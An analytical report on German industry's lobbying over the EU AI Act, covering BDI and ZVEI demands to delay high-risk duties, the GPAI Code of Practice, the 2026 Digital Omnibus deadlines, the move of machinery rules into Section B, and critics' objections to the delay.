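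In other respects, cep's criticism was the opposite of the BDI's. On the same day as the BDI, Küsters argued that the third draft was too weak. He said it had weakened the list of risks, restricted external audits, removed explicit protection for whistleblowers and replaced regular reassessments with occasional ones. He thought it largely codified what big American companies were already doing, and that large providers would benefit because they could carry out internal audits more easily.

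Seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act also complained to the Commission that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In 2023 the BDI had rejected an early assessment of a model's effects on democracy, so the draft had moved towards its position on this point.

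Both sides could be right, since a code can require a lot of paperwork and still leave out important risks. The final text of July 2025 partly addressed both complaints. It reduced the 16 safety commitments to ten, partly by merging them. It also required providers to consider risks to fundamental rights and to society when they identify systemic risks, though it named only four risks that they must assess in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers generally have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They also need outside evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when they cannot find qualified ones.

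Later events have supported the BDI's complaint about poor guidance more than its complaint about industrial use. The Code came out 23 days before the duties began, and the Commission was still publishing help with it in October 2026. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers only one of the ten commitments, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk, and includes a detailed checklist. Signing the Code also gives a provider less legal protection than following a harmonised standard would, because only standards bring a presumption of conformity. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for GPAI models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament.

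## Did German industry get the delay it asked for?

German industry got a delay, but a shorter one than the BDI had asked for. The BDI wanted 24 more months for all high-risk systems. The EU granted 16 months for the sensitive uses in Annex III and 12 months for AI in regulated products, and largely removed machinery from the Act.

The people who called for a delay in 2025 under the slogan "stop the clock" did not all want the same thing. Some wanted a fixed postponement, usually of two years. Others wanted the deadlines to depend on when the standards came, so that companies would always have a set time to prepare. The BDI also wanted to take products with their own safety laws out of the Act, and the heads of Siemens and SAP wanted the EU to rewrite its digital rules.

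### The campaign of summer 2025

In June 2025, CCIA Europe, a lobby group for technology companies, many of them American, made an early call for the EU to suspend the Act while the necessary standards were missing, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act CCIA Europe calls for temporary suspension of implementation of regulation*.

European companies followed on 3 July with an open letter to the Commission. The heads of 46 companies, forums and associations backed it, according to Heise's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*. The companies included Airbus, Lufthansa, the chip equipment maker ASML and the French AI developer Mistral. The letter's backers asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on duties for general-purpose models and high-risk systems, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. They wanted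 the EU to use the time to simplify the rules, as Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) explains.

Not all the signatories stood to gain from both parts of this request. Mistral makes general-purpose models, and its obligations were due to begin 30 days later. An airline mostly buys such models rather than making them, so a delay would also have postponed the information it could expect from its suppliers.

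A day before the letter, ZVEI (2025) had asked for transition periods tied to the availability of harmonised standards. It argued that authorities and notified bodies also needed the extra time. In October, ZVEI (2025) said 24 months after the standards became available would be realistic.

This is probably the fairest proposal for a company that wants to comply, because it guarantees it time to work with the finished standards. It is also the easiest to abuse, because industry experts help write the standards, and companies that disliked the law could have delayed it by working slowly. People applying for jobs or loans could not have known when the protection would begin.

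Roland Busch of Siemens and Christian Klein of SAP went further in a July interview with the *Frankfurter Allgemeine* newspaper, calling for a fundamental revision of the EU's rules on AI and data. Busch said he had not signed the open letter because it did not go far enough. The German government also wanted a moratorium, according to unnamed government sources cited in the business newspaper Handelsblatt, whose report is repeated in osna.fm's *AI Regulation Delay Looming for Europe*.

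### The BDI's paper of 15 July

The BDI's earliest known call to postpone duties already in law is in *Simplifying the EU’s Digital Rulebook* (2025), a position paper dated 15 July. The BDI may have made the demand earlier in a speech or interview. It had asked for a longer transition in 2023, but that was before the Act became law, and its liability paper of December 2024 relied on the original dates.

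On this evidence, the BDI joined the campaign about two weeks after ZVEI and the company heads. Both associations used almost the same words to ask for the transition periods to be linked to the standards, so the BDI may have borrowed from ZVEI, which is one of its members.

The BDI asked for several remedies that do not fit together very well. It wanted at least 24 more months for both Annex I and Annex III, with the transition periods linked to the standards. For the EU's digital laws in general, it suggested waiting until 36 months after the standards were available. It also wanted to exclude the products in Annex I from the Act, which would have made a new deadline for them unnecessary. Perhaps the BDI made several requests in the hope that one would succeed, or perhaps different member associations supplied different passages.

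The detailed proposal on products was milder than the summary. The BDI wanted to extend the arrangement for vehicles (Section B of Annex I) to machinery, medical devices and the other products in Section A, so that each sector's own rules would contain the requirements. It did not want any sector's rules to go beyond the Act. It argued that these products posed some of the lowest risks to fundamental rights but faced some of the most extensive duties.

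The BDI was recommending Section B for machine builders, yet it also complained that carmakers, who were already in Section B, faced a "particularly pressing risk of double regulation". It feared that the EU would add AI requirements to vehicle approval rules, which is how Section B is supposed to work.

The BDI also asked to postpone the duties for general-purpose models until August 2027. Those duties were due to begin 18 days after the request, and the EU could hardly have changed the law by then.

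Several of the BDI's other demands concerned overlaps with the rest of EU digital law:

- The Act's rules on transparency and data protection should match the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and data protection authorities should clarify how they would interpret cases such as AI in personnel management.
- Its provisions on sharing data should match the Data Act, which the BDI wanted to postpone by two years.
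- Companies in the same group should be able to supply each other with AI without falling under the Act, except where employees need protection.

The call to delay the AI Act was part of a wider campaign against the pace of EU digital law. The BDI wanted a similar delay under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the cybersecurity of digital products. Where standards for a type of product were late, it wanted mandatory assessments to start 36 months later.

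### From refusal to proposal

The Commission at first rejected the company heads' request. According to Agence Europe's headline, it was not open to a general grace period "at this stage".

Support for a delay then grew. In September 2025 Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank and author of an influential report on European competitiveness, called for a pause in the rules for high-risk systems. Denmark, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2025, also supported more time. On 19 November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI.

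Under the proposal, Annex III systems would have six months to comply, and AI in products twelve, after the Commission confirmed that standards or other help were ready. Even without that confirmation, the duties would start no later than 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

The BDI (2026) replied on 23 February that this was "a step in the right direction" but not enough. It wanted Parliament to separate the new dates from the rest of the package and adopt them first by a fast procedure. It warned that the original duties might otherwise begin in August 2026 while the EU was still discussing notified bodies and training data.

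The BDI now also wanted a fixed date, although in July it had asked for the date to depend on the standards. It complained that the Commission could "unilaterally trigger delays", which was strange because the outer dates applied anyway and the Commission's decision could only have brought the start forward. But the BDI's worry was reasonable. If the Commission had declared the standards ready in early 2027, a maker of recruitment software would have had six months to adopt them.

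According to the BDI, companies would depend on up to 35 standards, and implementing even one usually takes at least 12 months. The BDI gave no source for the 12 months, and a company can work on several standards at once. But six months looks short for a firm that has to change how it collects training data and then test its software again.

On 10 March, the BDI's Michael Dose and three colleagues repeated the demand for 24 months in *Digital Fitness Check* (2026), a paper on the EU's digital laws as a whole. They said the Commission's simplification proposals were "not bold enough".

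Holger Lösch focused on machinery in his statement for the BDI during the final negotiations that spring. He called longer transition periods a central element, but he also wanted the Act to exclude applications already covered by machinery law. He warned the negotiators against turning the extension into "a political pressure tool through overly tight timelines". He probably feared that, with August approaching, industry would have to accept the new dates without the change for machinery.

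The machinery question held up the agreement. Negotiators had expected to finish in late April but still disagreed about Annex I, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. KAN, a German commission that represents occupational safety in standard-setting, said the change for machinery came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

Parliament, the Council and the Commission reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament's responsible committees backed it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on digital omnibus gets green light*. The amendment came into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III duties were due to begin, although the BDI had called a timely decision "unrealistic".

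### What the BDI got

The European Union set fixed deadlines at the latest dates the Commission's proposal allowed. The table compares these with what industry had asked for, in months from August 2024, when the Act came into force. The ZVEI entry is based on CEN-CENELEC's forecast that the logging standard will appear in May 2027, and on the assumption that no other standard will come later.

| Proposal or law | Annex III, such as recruitment software | Annex I, AI in products |
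|---|---|---|
| Act of 2024 | August 2026 (24 months) | August 2027 (36 months) |
| BDI and BDA, 2023 | August 2027 (36 months) | August 2028 (48 months) |
| Open letter, 2025, and BDI, 2025 and 2026 | August 2028 (48 months) | August 2029 (60 months) |
| ZVEI, October 2025 | May 2029 (57 months) | May 2029 (57 months) |
| Amendment of July 2026 | 2 December 2027 (40 months) | 2 August 2028 (48 months) |

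The final periods of 40 and 48 months are close to the 36 and 48 that the BDI and BDA requested in 2023, but this does not show that the request influenced the law. *Kernforderungen zur EU-Regulierung Künstlicher Intelligenz* mentioned 48 months only as an example in brackets. The EU arrived at 48 months in 2026 by adding 12 to the 36 it had already granted. Lawmakers justified the change by saying that standards and authorities were not ready on time, and by then many companies and some governments also wanted a delay. In 2026 the BDI was asking for later dates than the EU adopted, and it would presumably have got them if it had dictated the timetable.

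The new dates also give companies less time to apply the standards than the BDI wanted. If the logging standard appears in May 2027, a maker of recruitment software will have about seven months to apply it, one month more than the six the BDI had called too short. A maker of medical software will have about 15 months.

The BDI got very little of the delay it wanted on transparency. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way, and Article 50(4) requires users to disclose deepfakes and some texts. The BDI wanted 12 more months for both duties, including for new systems. The Commission proposed six months for the marking duty, and only for systems already on the market. The final law cut this to four months, ending on 2 December 2026. The core transparency duties began on 2 August as planned, as Stephenson Harwood's *The "Digital Omnibus" on AI* (2026)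 pointed out. The amendment did not change the start date of the duties for general-purpose models either.

The BDI did much better on machinery, which moved from Section A to Section B, so the robot builder's person detector no longer has to meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. They must cover the same subjects, including data, human oversight, quality management and accident reporting, and ensure a consistent level of protection. The builder will therefore have one law to follow, though the work required will probably not fall by much.

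BDI's *AI Act Omnibus* said that AI under the Machinery Regulation would "no longer be automatically classified as high-risk". This is misleading because the Act's classification rule still applies to machinery. The detector remains a high-risk system, but the duties that apply to it are in a different law.

Other products stayed in Section A. For these, the Commission must decide by August 2027 which of the Act's requirements it can limit because a product law already gives equal protection. The lawmakers also narrowed the meaning of "safety function" and made clear that it excludes convenience, performance optimisation and quality control unrelated to safety. This changes little for the robot builder's second camera, which already wasn't high-risk.

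Lawmakers did not grant the BDI's requests for a wider research exemption and for a definition of AI based on adaptivity. They also kept the detailed codes for notified bodies, which the BDI had called unnecessary complexity.

Business associations were pleased with the deal but wanted more. In *EU Trilogverhandlungen AI Act* (2026), Bitkom's Susanne Dehmel welcomed the extra time and the relief for industrial AI but said the compromise fell short of what was possible and necessary. DIGITALEUROPE, the European technology association, complained in *AI omnibus* (2026) that medical devices had been left out. It also said the change for machinery would save a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year. That estimate seems high, since the original Act already let manufacturers combine the two assessments.

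### The case against waiting

A coalition of 127 civil society groups, trade unions and other organisations urged the Commission to abandon the Omnibus plans, according to The Machine Herald (2026), a news site with AI-written articles. Finance Watch, which campaigns on financial regulation, warned that if the high-risk rules were delayed, a person denied a loan by a biased AI system might have no recourse and might never learn what had happened.

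The warning is partly right. The Act requires companies that use an Annex III system to make decisions about people to tell those people, and it requires the system's provider to check its training data for bias. Both duties moved to December 2027 with the others.

But the person would still have some recourse under the GDPR, which, as ZVEI noted in another context, applies to many of the same systems because they process personal data. It already gives people the right to information about fully automated decisions and the right to contest them. These rights help only after a refusal, and only if the applicant uses them, whereas the AI Act is supposed to make the provider look for the bias before anyone applies.

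Some of the harm could also last longer than the delay. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, and a later deadline means that more systems qualify. Under the amendment, the exemption covers the whole type and model, so a company that sells one copy of its recruitment software in November 2027 can keep selling that version after the duties begin. The BDI had welcomed this reading of the law and wanted it in the articles themselves, but it stayed in the recitals. However, companies update most software often, and a large enough update would end the exemption. Systems for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.

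The delay was also unfair to companies that had prepared for August 2026. They had already paid for risk analyses and tests, while their competitors could put off the expense for another 16 months. The BDI argued in July 2025 that keeping the deadlines would make many companies postpone investment in high-risk AI, because legal uncertainty was too great without standards. This may be true, but it does not make the delay fairer to companies that invested anyway.

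Opponents also objected that reopening the law would create new uncertainty, and in the first half of 2026 it did. Companies had to prepare for the August deadline without knowing whether it would change. The BDI had proposed deciding the dates first, which would have shortened this period. The lawmakers seem to have recognised the danger, since they chose fixed dates and wrote that they wanted to avoid further delays.

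Machine builders still face some uncertainty. The Commission's new machinery requirements must apply by August 2028, but the amendment sets no earlier deadline for publishing them. If they appear in spring 2028, the robot builder will again have only a few months to prepare. Kara (2026) warned in *AI Omnibus Implementation Rollbacks* that separate rules for industrial AI could fragment the law and favour established companies over start-ups. An established machine builder does know machinery law better than a new software company, but the start-up would have had to learn that law anyway to sell a safety component.

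Consumer advocates feared that the deal would reduce protection, according to Table.Media's *Trilogue outcome on the AI Omnibus* (2026). The BDI had already addressed this kind of criticism in July 2025, when it wrote that simplification could not come from "reducing the rights of natural persons" and argued that AI in products posed little risk to those rights. That argument is a fair defence of a delay for a robot cell but a poor one for recruitment software, and the BDI asked for the same 24 months for both.

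In February 2026 the BDI also renewed its objection to the assessment of effects on fundamental rights and asked the EU to delete Article 27, which requires it. The BDI said the assessment covered practically the same concerns as the impact assessments under the GDPR. The two overlap, but the GDPR assessment is about the processing of personal data, and a system can treat a group of people unfairly even if it handles their data properly.

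Trade unions had a particular reason to object, because Annex III covers software that selects applicants and monitors workers. In *Digital Fitness Check*, in March 2026, Dose and colleagues opposed any new EU law on AI at work. They argued that existing laws, including the AI Act, already protected workers sufficiently and that the EU should first fully implement them. They also asked for another 24 months before the Act's high-risk rules, including those for the workplace, would apply.
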